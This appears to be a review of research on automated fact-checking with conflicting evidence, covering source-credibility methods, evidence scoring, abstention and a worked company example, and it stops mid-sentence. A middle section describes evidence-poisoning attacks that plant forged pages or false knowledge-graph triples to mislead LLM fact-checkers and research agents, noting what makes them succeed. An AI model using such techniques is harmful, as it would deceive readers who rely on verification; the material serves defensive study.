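People often judge a report by who published it, and a system can tell a language model who published each source. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called CONFACT to test whether this helps. One claim in the dataset is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team over remarks by President Macron. A page from Mehr News Agency supports the claim, while a BBC page quotes Pogba calling the reports "total fake".

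The researchers started with 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had found true or false. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and collected the first ten pages Google returned. GPT-4 then judged the stance of every page. It found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of these.

For the background of each publisher, Ge and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They tried the information at three points in the pipeline:

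- **Before ranking**, the system discards pages from publishers with low ratings.
- **During ranking**, it adds a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, so that passages from better publishers move up.
- **At the answer stage**, it leaves the ranking alone and puts a description of the publisher next to each passage in the prompt.

These are the results, in per cent, for two of the three models on the 611 claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a method that neglects one of the answers scores badly.

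| Method | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, macro-F1 | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no background | 71.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Step-by-step answer, no background | 77.6 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| Majority vote over passages | 79.9 | 46.0 | 79.5 | 45.8 |
| Low-rated publishers discarded | 71.5 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Credibility added to ranking | 67.8 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
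| Direct answer with background | 73.2 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Step-by-step answer with background | 78.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

Majority vote has the best accuracy for Llama 3.1 and almost the best for Mistral, but accuracy is a poor measure here because the right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims. A program that always answered "no" would be 79.5% accurate. The low macro-F1 suggests that majority vote answered "no" to almost every claim.

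The background helps most at the answer stage, but even there the gain is small. With the same prompt, it raised macro-F1 by about two points, except when Llama 3.1 answered step by step, where it made no real difference. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1, but their published scores do not support it. *ConflictScore* reports an even smaller effect from a preliminary trial. When a model judged the trustworthiness of documents before revising its answers, the score on questions about common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

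Adding credibility to the ranking lowered every score in the table. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible publisher may not have the most relevant passage, so the system can push the best evidence out of the prompt. Discarding pages can also remove good evidence. A single score also leaves out most of what a written description contains.

Expert ratings are hard to replace. The human annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also considered trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Ge and colleagues filled gaps in the ratings with descriptions written by a language model, but this did not improve the results overall.

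A publisher's reputation is also weak evidence that a particular page is current. W4 could be on the site of an excellent business magazine and still name the wrong chief executive. Ratings of news outlets do not cover K, although someone may have rated the publisher of the triple's reference.

### Scoring each item of evidence

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, score the individual item instead of just its publisher. Their system, also called CoVer, first puts every item into a common format that keeps its text and details such as the source's address. A language model then gives the item a stance (support, refute or irrelevant) and four scores between 0 and 1:

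- **Directness**, d: whether the item addresses the central point of the claim.
- **Attribute alignment**, a: whether the entity, time, place and numbers match.
- **Reliability**, r: how trustworthy the source appears from its details.
- **Informativeness**, u: how much factual content the item has, as opposed to headlines or quoted rumours.

The quality of the item is the plain average, q = (d + a + r + u) / 4. CoVer adds up the qualities on each side:

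A_support = Σ q over supporting items
A_refute = Σ q over refuting items

The claim remains under consideration only if A_support is greater than A_refute. A tie counts as "refuted", as does a case with no relevant evidence, because both sums are then zero.

If support wins, CoVer keeps the supporting items above a quality threshold and asks the model whether they entail the claim. Any answer other than yes leads to "refuted". A final call checks that the items directly confirm the central point and do not merely repeat a rumour or describe a different time or entity. CoVer labels a claim "supported" only if it passes the sum and both checks, and "refuted" otherwise.

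Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called ContraNote from Community Notes on X. It contains 33,686 posts on which note writers disagreed, some calling the post misleading and others defending it. A post counts as refuted if raters found at least one of the critical notes helpful. It counts as supported if raters rejected all the critical notes and most of the notes defended the post. This gave 27,445 refuted posts and 6,241 supported ones.

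| Method on ContraNote | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 81.5% | 50.0% |
| CoVer | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| CONFACT's method, one model call | 82.8% | 76.1% |
| CONFACT's method, as many calls as CoVer | 85.5% | 66.0% |

CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, less than five percentage points higher than always answering "refuted" would achieve. It correctly identified 97.6% of the refuted posts but only 31.4% of the supported ones. The method from CONFACT, which gives the model the publisher's background, correctly identified 65.7% of the supported posts and 86.5% of the refuted ones. Its accuracy was lower than CoVer's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

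Some of CoVer's misses may be due to the labels. In about a third of the conflicts that two researchers coded by hand, the writers disagreed about whether the post needed a note, for instance because it was satire, so a "supported" post of that kind is not necessarily true. Still, removing the step that puts evidence into a common format raised balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 71.2% and lowered accuracy by only two points, so the complete system seems to favour "refuted" too much.

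CoVer did better on two other tests. On CONFACT's 611 claims, its balanced accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 77.4% for CONFACT's own method. On ContraNote's second task, deciding whether a given note is the one that raters found helpful, its macro-F1 was 88.5%, and the next best method's was 80.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried many alternatives to equal weights, but macro-F1 never varied by more than 1.3 points on any dataset. Deciding ties in favour of the claim had a larger effect. It lowered the score by about 2 points on the second ContraNote task, but raised it by about 4 on the CONFACT claims that people had confirmed. Anyone building a fact-checking system should therefore test the rule for ties on the kind of claims the system will receive.

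### Listing the answers before choosing one

Zhao and colleagues, whose ConflictQA benchmark tests models on conflicts between triples and text, propose a method that does not require scoring the sources. Their two-stage prompt, XoT, is meant to keep the model from settling on one kind of evidence too early. In the first stage, the model lists every answer that any of the evidence supports, without judging which is right, and briefly explains each. In the second, it compares the explanations and chooses an answer.

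This helped GPT-4o on two-source questions with wrong triples, where its F1 score rose from 51.0% to 61.0%. But on single-source questions with wrong text, it cut Qwen3-8B's exact match from 52.4% to 21.6%. These are the exact-match scores on single-source questions for four of the models:

| Model | Triples wrong, direct | Triples wrong, XoT | Text wrong, direct | Text wrong, XoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
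| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 | 13.3 | 52.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 43.1 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 33.2 | 36.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| o3-mini | 38.0 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |

XoT raised all four models' scores when the triples were wrong and lowered them when the text was wrong. The two scores ended up almost equal for every model except Qwen3-8B, as one would expect if XoT removed the preference for triples without helping the models tell which source was right. The sum of GPT-4o's two scores rose from 79% to 85%, still below the 100% expected from a model that read both sources perfectly and picked one at random. The sums for the other three models fell.

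The method also discards useful information, because Zhao and colleagues tell the model not to name the source of the evidence in its explanations. That may reduce bias towards one format, but for Norvane it could hide that W1 is the company's own announcement. Builders who use XoT for fact-checking should probably require each explanation to include the source and its date.

### Choosing a method to fit the conflict

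*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) deals with a different conflict, between retrieved text and the model's memory. The system turns the text into triples and links them into paths. It then measures the model's uncertainty about its answer with and without each path. It keeps the paths that raise uncertainty by more than a set amount, on the reasoning that such a path contradicts an error in the model's memory. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on four sets of questions was 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary retrieval.

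TruthfulRAG treats the text as right and the model's memory as wrong. If the model learned about Norvane before March 2026, the path to Reyes should conflict with its memory, and the system would keep the correct evidence. But a model trained later would already have Reyes in its memory, so the path to Brook would conflict with it, and the system could keep that path instead.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first classifies each conflict. If the sources come from different periods, it prefers the latest. If they express opinions, it presents all of them. It ranks the sources only when the conflict is factual, using their authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others. It gives more weight to the criteria on which the sources differ more. In 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the source that people considered right 82.7% of the time, compared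 with 71.2% for equal weights and 78.3% for a language model choosing directly.

Sorting the conflicts by kind improved accuracy, even though the classifier identified the kind correctly only 74.3% of the time. On 500 questions, most with conflicts that the researchers had planted in the evidence, the full system answered 71.4% correctly, compared with 63.5% when it treated every conflict as factual.

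### The order of the steps in the Norvane case

CoVer's sum shows how the treatment of time and copying affects the Norvane verdict. The example uses illustrative qualities of 0.75 for K, 0.9 for W1, 0.6 each for W2 and W3, and 0.5 for W4.

| Evidence counted | Support | Refute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five items | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | Supported |
| W2 and W3 merged into W1 | 0.9 | 1.25 | Refuted |
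| W2 and W3 merged, K and W4 removed as out of date | 0.9 | 0 | Supported |

The first verdict is correct only because the sum counts one announcement three times. Merging the copies fixes the triple counting but makes the verdict wrong, because K and W4, which are stale, still count in full against the claim. A builder who added copy detection to a system with no time check might see accuracy fall on claims like this one and wrongly blame the copy detection.

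The time check therefore has to come before the weighing. Once it has removed K and W4, support for the claim outweighs opposition by 2.1 to 0 if the system misses the copies and by 0.9 to 0 if it finds them. The case for removing W4 is weaker because the page has no date, but removing only K gives the same verdict, with support ahead by 0.9 to 0.5.

CoVer considers time as part of attribute alignment, but averaging weakens its effect. An item with full marks for directness, reliability and informativeness but zero for alignment still gets a quality of 0.75, the same value assumed for K. A reliable source should not make up for evidence being about the wrong period. It is safer to use the time check to decide which items enter the sum, and then use the quality scores to weigh them. K can stay in the system's records for claims about earlier years.

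The system should then merge copied items before it adds anything up. The merged item should keep the original's quality and date, because a page copied this week may contain information from years ago. Copying can affect the refuting side too. If the author of W4 took Brook's name from the graph, K and W4 are one piece of evidence, and merging them would reduce the refuting total from 1.25 to 0.75. Support would then win by 0.9 to 0.75 even without a time check, but a slightly lower score for W1 would reverse the verdict.

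## When the contradicting evidence was planted

Suppose that Norvane never replaced Alan Brook and that someone forged W1. K and W4 are then correct, and the claim about Reyes is false. The verifier would still discard K and W4 as out of date and accept the claim, as it correctly did in the original case, because the five checks cannot detect a forgery.

Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a forger can imitate an authoritative source, publish the same falsehood many times, and write about the exact claim that a verifier will check. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, measured the effect of targeting specific claims. They added material to the Wikipedia text that a verifier called CorefBERT searched for evidence on FEVER claims. Adding 74 million news documents that shared keywords with the claims lowered its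 accuracy from 73.1% to 70.4%. Adding about a million passages from fake articles, which a language model had written for each claim, lowered it to 28.6%.

### Planting, altering and hiding

An attacker can plant new evidence, or alter or hide existing evidence. Du and colleagues tested planting and altering on three verifiers, using claims whose correct verdict was "refuted" or "not enough information". To alter evidence, they inserted a reworded version of the claim into an existing article on the subject. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

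| Verifier | No attack | Fake articles added | Only one planted sentence retrieved | Existing articles altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1 | 28.6 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| KGAT | 70.8 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 37.2 |
| MLA | 75.9 | 51.9 | 60.9 | 52.7 |

A single planted sentence caused most of the accuracy loss for CorefBERT and KGAT. The fake articles were most effective on claims with no genuine evidence against them. They reduced CorefBERT's accuracy from 74.0% to 39.6% on refuted claims, but from 72.1% to 17.5% on claims that should have been labelled "not enough information". A small company like Norvane, which few people write about, is therefore more exposed than a famous one. The experiment may overstate the danger somewhat, because the generator copied the claim word for word in about 20% of cases.

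Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, also studied hiding evidence, which they call camouflaging. In one version, they disguised sentences so that a program would misread them while people saw no change. This cut KGAT's accuracy on true claims from 89.0% to 39.7% when the disguised sentences replaced the originals, but only to 88.3% when the originals stayed in the collection. Planting evidence rewritten to agree with a false claim worked in both cases, cutting accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 49.2% when it replaced the original and to 51.2% when it stood beside it.

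Attacks on true claims were harder. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims to 150 true claims and generated evidence for them. In many cases the verifier kept its verdict of "supported" even though the planted sentences contradicted the claim and outnumbered the genuine one. The researchers suspect that the model searches for any agreement with the claim and ignores the rest, in which case the result would not show robustness. FLEEK has the same weakness because it accepts a claim on one supporting item, so a forger needs to plant only one page to get a false claim accepted.

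### Newer models and planted evidence

These verifiers were small models from before ChatGPT, but larger models are also vulnerable. *ADMIT (2025)* reports an attack that changed fact-checking decisions 86% of the time on average across 11 large language models, even though planted text made up less than one millionth of the collection. The attack also worked despite strong genuine counter-evidence.

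Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, counted 53 published attacks and found defences against only 13 of them. Thirteen of the 53 attacks tamper with evidence, and only two of those had a defence. One of these two attacks adds irrelevant articles and the other leaves out details, so the survey lists no defence against planted falsehoods. It also describes an attack that uses a fact-checker's own justifications to write better false evidence, so explaining verdicts to readers makes a fact-checker easier to attack.

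*GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 638 claims with three documents each, and replaced none, one, two or all three with misleading ones. On average, genuine documents with a few key facts changed did more harm than wholly invented ones. Scores were low even without an attack, partly because the test used six verdicts, from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain".

| Method | None altered | One | Two | Three |
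|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| Assessment in several stages | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| Fact-by-fact checking | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Arguments for both sides, then a judgement | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

With one altered document, the simplest method held up best for both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Arguing both sides did worst with GPT-5.4, probably because one side then argues for the false document. Its errors were often mild, though. On a score that gives partial credit for a nearby verdict, it fell only from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is consistent with the model giving more verdicts such as "half true". Some of the loss in every row also comes from removing the genuine document that the altered one replaced.

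### One false document in a long investigation

Agents that search many times before writing a report have more chances to find evidence against a planted document. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps them notice one, using 100 research tasks. For each task, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, in various styles and attributed to institutions of varying authority. Five models with web search then examined each document, and the researchers kept only the 5,933 that all five recognised as misleading. They added these to the search results of two open-source research agents, each run on three different language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

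No report did so when no document was planted, but 54.7% did when one was. Adding more documents made little difference overall, with the rate peaking at 61.0% with three and falling to 58.3% with five. The effect was larger for Google's Gemini Deep Research, whose rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

The appearance of planted documents clearly affected the open-source agents. Attacks succeeded 61.0% of the time when the document appeared to come from a high-authority institution and 46.2% when it appeared to come from a low-authority one. The success rate was 61.0% for documents styled as research papers, 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. A verifier that trusts pages because they look scholarly can be misled, since forgers can imitate that style at will.

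Timing had the largest effect. The false conclusion reached the final report in 40.5% of cases when the document arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Later research seems to have displaced some of the falsehoods that arrived early, whereas the agent made no further checks after the late ones arrived.

Zhu and colleagues present their documents as a stand-in for misleading material already online, not as an active attack. Their most useful finding for builders is that models that could identify each document as misleading when asked to examine it still adopted its conclusion during another task. A fact-checking system should therefore examine a decisive page in a separate task before passing it to the model that gives the verdict.

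### What a knowledge graph adds

All of these experiments used only text, so any benefit of a knowledge graph against planted pages is an inference. A graph should help most against attacks that hide evidence. Those attacks failed when the original sentence survived, and a triple is a second record of the same fact, which editing a web page cannot change.

The graph gives some protection against planted evidence because K contradicts the forged W1. A verifier that reads only the web would have just the undated W4 as evidence against W1. But a verifier that also uses the graph loses this protection if it lets W1 alone close K's period. A safer rule is to end an old triple only when a source that does not depend on the new page, such as an official company register, confirms the change. Under this rule, the verifier would take longer to accept the genuine announcement in the original case.

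Attackers can also plant false evidence in the graph itself. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, added up to 20 false triples per question to extracts from the Freebase graph that averaged about 4,200 triples. They used only entities and relations already in the graph, and deleted nothing. Of the four question-answering systems they tested on the altered graph, RoG was the worst affected. Its F1 score fell from 70.3% to 38.1%, while GCR's fell from 71.1% to 63.9%. Random false triples lowered RoG's score only to 67.4%, so here too the choice of false evidence mattered more than the amount. The researchers suggest that GCR resisted better because one model proposes answers and a separate, general-purpose model chooses among them.

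Unlike that experiment, Wikidata has editors who can remove false triples. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a classifier that catches 89% of vandalism while reducing the work of the volunteers who review edits by 98%. It relies heavily on the characteristics of the user who made the edit, so a patient attacker with a well-established account would presumably be harder to catch. These figures also depend on what counts as vandalism. The corpus in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) takes its labels from a feature that editors use to undo damaging edits, so a false statement that nobody noticed counts as a good one.

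### When the graph and the web share an origin

Agreement between a graph and a web page is reassuring only if the two have independent sources, and often they don't. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, Wikidata's editors copy from web pages, and journalists consult both. In 2008 an American student, as a joke, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source. A fact-checker would have found several pages that agreed and a reference to a real newspaper.

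Propagandists place a claim with a minor outlet in the hope that a larger one will repeat it, a tactic known as trading up the chain. The final publisher may have an excellent reputation, so its credibility score will not reveal that the claim was planted.

When a knowledge graph and the web draw on the same source, the same errors appear in both far more often than they would by chance. A verifier that treats their agreement as independent confirmation will therefore accept more false claims than expected.

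Long-lasting manipulation of Wikipedia is well documented. Du and colleagues cite a nationalist bias that persisted in the Croatian edition for at least ten years, and edits by a medical-device company's employees that favoured treatments using its product. Abdelnabi and Fritz mention what seems to be the medical-device case, in which an editor changed the description of a procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". They also cite edits that removed political scandals. Edits like these are harder to spot than ordinary vandalism, which is usually crude, because they read like normal encyclopedia text.

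### Defences and what they cost

A system can try to filter out planted text before it reaches the verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) proposes GLAD, a filter that retrieves 20 passages and discards the ten that differ most from the others in meaning and vocabulary. GLAD caught 70% to 86% of planted sentences. An older filter caught only 27% to 38% of these sentences, although it had caught 94% in its developers' own tests against cruder attacks. On LIAR-RAW, a set of political claims with six possible verdicts, planted text cut one configuration's F1 score from 26.6% to 13.3%, and GLAD raised it to 23.9%. With no planted text present, GLAD made no measurable difference.

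GLAD has not been tested with live search. Qazi and colleagues planted text only in the evidence used to train the verifier, and the attacker did not know about the filter. Discarding outliers is also risky when facts change. On the day Norvane announces a new chief executive, the announcement contradicts years of pages naming Brook, so the filter might discard it. Genuine pages also become outliers if forgeries outnumber them.

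Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest looking for contradictions in the details instead. In one of their examples, three planted sentences all name the wrong distributor for the film *Soul Food* but give different release dates, in 2004, 2009 and 2012. Checking such details takes extra searches, and a careful forger would keep the story consistent. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test the method.

Telling an agent to be careful helps only somewhat. Zhu and colleagues instructed one of their agents to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until other evidence confirmed it. Depending on the model, this reduced adoption of the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%. Adding a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, instead of the instruction, reduced adoption to 20–58% but required another round of searches. With both measures, adoption was 15–62%. For one model, the combination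 was worse than either measure alone, perhaps because the second agent found the planted documents again and accepted them as true.

Provenance and independence checks directly address shared origin. If K's reference is W4, the system can merge the two as it would any other copies. The information is hard to collect, though, because pages often don't name their sources and some triples have no reference. Wang and colleagues built a graph linking their 638 claims to 11,313 items of evidence and 4,120 publishers. It would let a program trace reused sources, but they did not test it as a defence. A graph built from retrieved pages would also not be an independent check on those pages, because a planted page would add its falsehood to the graph.

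A system can also check the knowledge graph's edit history to see who added a statement, when, and whether other editors have challenged it. However, this makes correct edits by new contributors look suspicious too. Another precaution is to wait before trusting a new statement, so that editors have time to remove vandalism. But facts already reach Wikidata late, and waiting adds to the delay. It also would not have helped against a bias that lasted ten years. It is probably better to admit new statements immediately but not let them settle a claim alone until the waiting period is over.

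None of these studies tested its defence on a verifier that uses both a knowledge graph and the web. The filter and the careful agents worked with text only, and the Wikidata classifier classifies edits, not claims. The published figures will probably change when the two sources are combined, particularly if one attacker has planted the same falsehood in both.

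## What verdict to give when the conflict cannot be resolved

If nobody can establish whether W1 is genuine, the verifier still has to return a result for the claim about Dana Reyes. It can pick a side and answer "supported" or "refuted", abstain (usually by answering "not enough information"), answer "conflicting evidence", or withhold a verdict and refer the claim to a person.

"Not enough information" and "conflicting evidence" both leave the claim undecided, but they may call for different next steps. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of how language models use these two labels, Xu (2026) argues that more searching can fix a lack of evidence but not a conflict, because both sides are already present. This is too strong for a system with live search, which might still find a source that settles the question, such as a company register. The system should look for that kind of source, since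 more pages naming Reyes or Brook would not help.

### Weighing a wrong verdict against a referral

The best choice depends on how likely each verdict is to be wrong and on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence that remains after the five checks and the merging of copies. Let L be the cost of a wrong verdict, U the cost of leaving the claim open, R the cost of a referral in time and delay, and e the chance that the person gets it wrong. The expected costs are:

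- supported: (1 − p) × L
- refuted: p × L
- left open: U
- referred: R + e × L

The system picks the option with the lowest cost. Suppose that W1 is on a website that the system cannot link to Norvane, and that 70% of such announcements have turned out to be genuine. With illustrative costs of L = 10, U = 2.5 and R = 1, and a person who is wrong 5% of the time, the result is:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
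|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.3 × 10 | 3.0 |
| Refuted | 0.7 × 10 | 7.0 |
| Left open | Fixed | 2.5 |
| Referred | 1 + 0.05 × 10 | 1.5 |

The system should refer the claim to a human fact-checker or, if nobody is available, leave it open and answer "conflicting evidence". It should answer "supported" only if p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 85%, or above 75% when nobody is available. The harm from a wrong verdict and the delay from a referral can vary between claims. For example, a false report about a listed company could move its share price, and a referral takes longer when the queue is long.

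Xu traces this kind of rule to Chow, who proposed in 1957 that a character-reading program should decline to answer whenever no answer was likely enough. Finding p is difficult. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute, because a model can be confident in one side while good evidence exists for the other. A panel of three models had an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side on claims labelled as conflicting, and 0.93 when it correctly picked a side on other claims. The panel refuted "face masks cause hypoxia" with a confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included a possible exception for people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

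A builder should therefore check for conflict in a separate step and estimate p from how often the system's earlier verdicts on similar evidence were correct.

### Two problems under one label

AVeriTeC's fourth verdict is called "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" because Schlichtkrull and colleagues use it for misleading claims as well as disputed ones. The two kinds of claim have little in common except that a plain "supported" or "refuted" would misrepresent both.

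Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, a 2020 claim that the USA "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". In the evidence, emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. None of these figures contradicts another. Whether the claim is fair depends on which years the speaker had in mind, and a good answer would supply the missing year. The Norvane claim instead requires someone to find out which source is right.

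If a system uses one label for both problems, readers cannot tell which one applies. Builders can easily avoid this by storing two labels and merging them only when they need a score on AVeriTeC.

The mixture also makes the labels less reliable. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that annotators cannot apply the label consistently because it combines two separate decisions. Xu had two reviewers label 20 AVeriTeC claims under the same written rules. One marked three claims as unresolved conflicts and the other marked two, with none in common. The trial was small, but it suggests that some of the "errors" in the results below are disagreements about the label.

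### How systems score on conflicting claims

In the second AVeriTeC shared task, seven teams entered systems that had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The test had 1,000 claims from 2024. A verdict counted only if the system had also found more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence.

| Correct verdict | Share of claims | Average score | Best score |
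|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22.2% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Refuted | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Not enough information | 4.2% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting evidence | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Only 17 claims were conflicting, so the best score of 0.06 corresponds to one correct answer. Five of the seven systems got none right. Some teams dropped the two rare labels, which makes sense in a competition where almost three-quarters of the claims are false.

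Poor searching does not fully explain these scores. Akhtar and colleagues also had people choose verdicts based on the same evidence the systems had retrieved. Where people judged the evidence to be conflicting, the systems had answered "refuted" 65% of the time, "supported" 24% and "conflicting evidence" 6%. The sample was small.

Usmanova and colleagues later tested ten systems on AVeriTeC, including the winner of that shared task. Their F1 scores on the conflicting class ranged from 0 to 0.22. Random guessing scored 0.14, and six of the ten did worse, including the winner, which scored 0. The best system was a small classifier that read only the claim and none of the evidence. It had presumably learned how misleading claims tend to be worded, which would not help with Norvane.

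Newer models do much better when they have good evidence and clear instructions. Xu gave four of them the annotators' evidence for 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The main prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting evidence", told the models not to pick one side when the evidence was mixed, and included three examples. A second prompt described each label in a few words. The figures are percentages of the 150 claims.

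| Model | Answered "conflicting" | Picked a side | Picked a side with the short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.3 | 29.3 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 30.0 | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.3 | 48.0 | 63.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72.0 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

A builder who only lists four labels in the prompt can therefore expect a one-sided verdict on most conflicting claims. However, the detailed prompt seems to increase false reports of conflict. In Xu's results table, it produces 2 to 15 more of them per 100 claims with one-sided evidence, although one passage of the paper describes the change as a reduction.

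Models often pick a side even though they can recognise the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each model only whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they found both in only 8% and 12%. (The other two models failed Xu's checks on whether the question worked for them.)

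This suggests asking models about conflict before asking for a verdict. When Xu had them list the evidence for each side first, three of the four picked a side less often. But for GPT-5.6 Terra, this was partly because it reported conflict more often in general. It gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but made 11 more false reports of conflict on the other claims. gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer one-sided verdicts with no increase in false reports.

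A majority vote can hide a conflict that one model detected. In 13 of the 27 cases where Xu's panel wrongly picked a side, one of its three models had not picked a side but was outvoted. When the panel instead reported a conflict if any model detected one, the share of conflicting claims it identified rose from 77% to 89%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

### The Tribunal study

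A more elaborate procedure might handle disagreement better than a single reading. The Pavlíček group tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), using 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 45 were conflicting and 45 lacked enough information. For each claim, every procedure received the same evidence, which combined the annotators' answers with some answers written for other claims.

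The simplest procedure was a single judge, meaning one call to a language model. Another put the question to the same judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. The most elaborate was the Tribunal:

1. Two roles, the Advocate and the Challenger, separately propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the evidence.
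3. An Auditor, who does not know what each quotation was meant to prove, decides what it establishes.
4. The program accepts a quotation if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it. It then works out the verdict from the accepted quotations. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The study's rule for conflicts is narrower than AVeriTeC's. The judge may answer "conflicting" only if some passages establish the claim, others contradict the same assertion, and nothing in the passages, such as a correction or a later date, resolves the disagreement. This works well for the Norvane claim. The judge cannot answer "conflicting" in the original case, where W1's date resolves the disagreement, and may do so if W1 is unconfirmed. But the rule does not cover cherry-picking, so a judge that follows it will miss some claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting.

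With Qwen 3.5 9B (9 billion parameters), the single judge was correct on 186 claims, and the vote of five was correct on 196. The Tribunal was correct on 164 with the same model in every role, and on between 153 and 164 across six combinations of models. On the 45 conflicting claims, the 9B judge was right seven times and the vote six times. Judges using larger models were each right at most once, and none of the Tribunals was right on any. A Tribunal can answer "conflicting" only if the Auditor accepts quotations on both sides, which happened in 2 of the six versions' 958 verdicts.

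The Tribunal scored lower mainly because it abstained often. The 9B version abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of them. When the Tribunal decided, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge. Some abstentions came from the program's rules rather than weak evidence. For the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. All six versions abstained, at least one because a rule required the claim to name a period.

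Counting correct labels gives an unnecessary abstention the same score as a wrong verdict. The ranking changes under the penalties from the Norvane example, which are 10 for a wrong verdict and 2.5 for a claim left open. The few runs that failed count as claims left open.

| Procedure | Correct labels | Wrong verdicts | Left open | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 49 | 88 | 710 |
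| Single judge, 9B | 186 | 50 | 97 | 742.5 |
| Tribunal, 9B | 164 | 36 | 134 | 695 |
| Single judge, 27B | 156 | 28 | 154 | 665 |

The procedure with the fewest correct labels has the lowest cost because it makes the fewest wrong verdicts. It also uses a single model call, so it processes far less text than the Tribunal. If a person could take every open claim at a cost of 1.5, referring all 300 would reduce the total cost further, to 450, because even the 27B judge was wrong in 19% of the cases it decided and the rule allows at most 15%. Few organisations have the staff to check every open claim, which is a reason to use a stronger model than these.

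A system that abstains often may still decide claims on which it should abstain. In another test, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, the 9B Tribunal 38 and the 27B judge 21. The Tribunal refuted one claim, that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365.

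### What a conflict report should contain

The label "conflicting evidence" is of little use to a reader by itself. Professional fact-checkers want automated explanations that they can replicate and verify, according to research by Warren and colleagues that *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites. They also want an explanation to name the evidence behind the verdict and to say what is uncertain or missing. For a conflict, that means giving both statements, the source and date of each, and what would settle the question. A report on Norvane might read:

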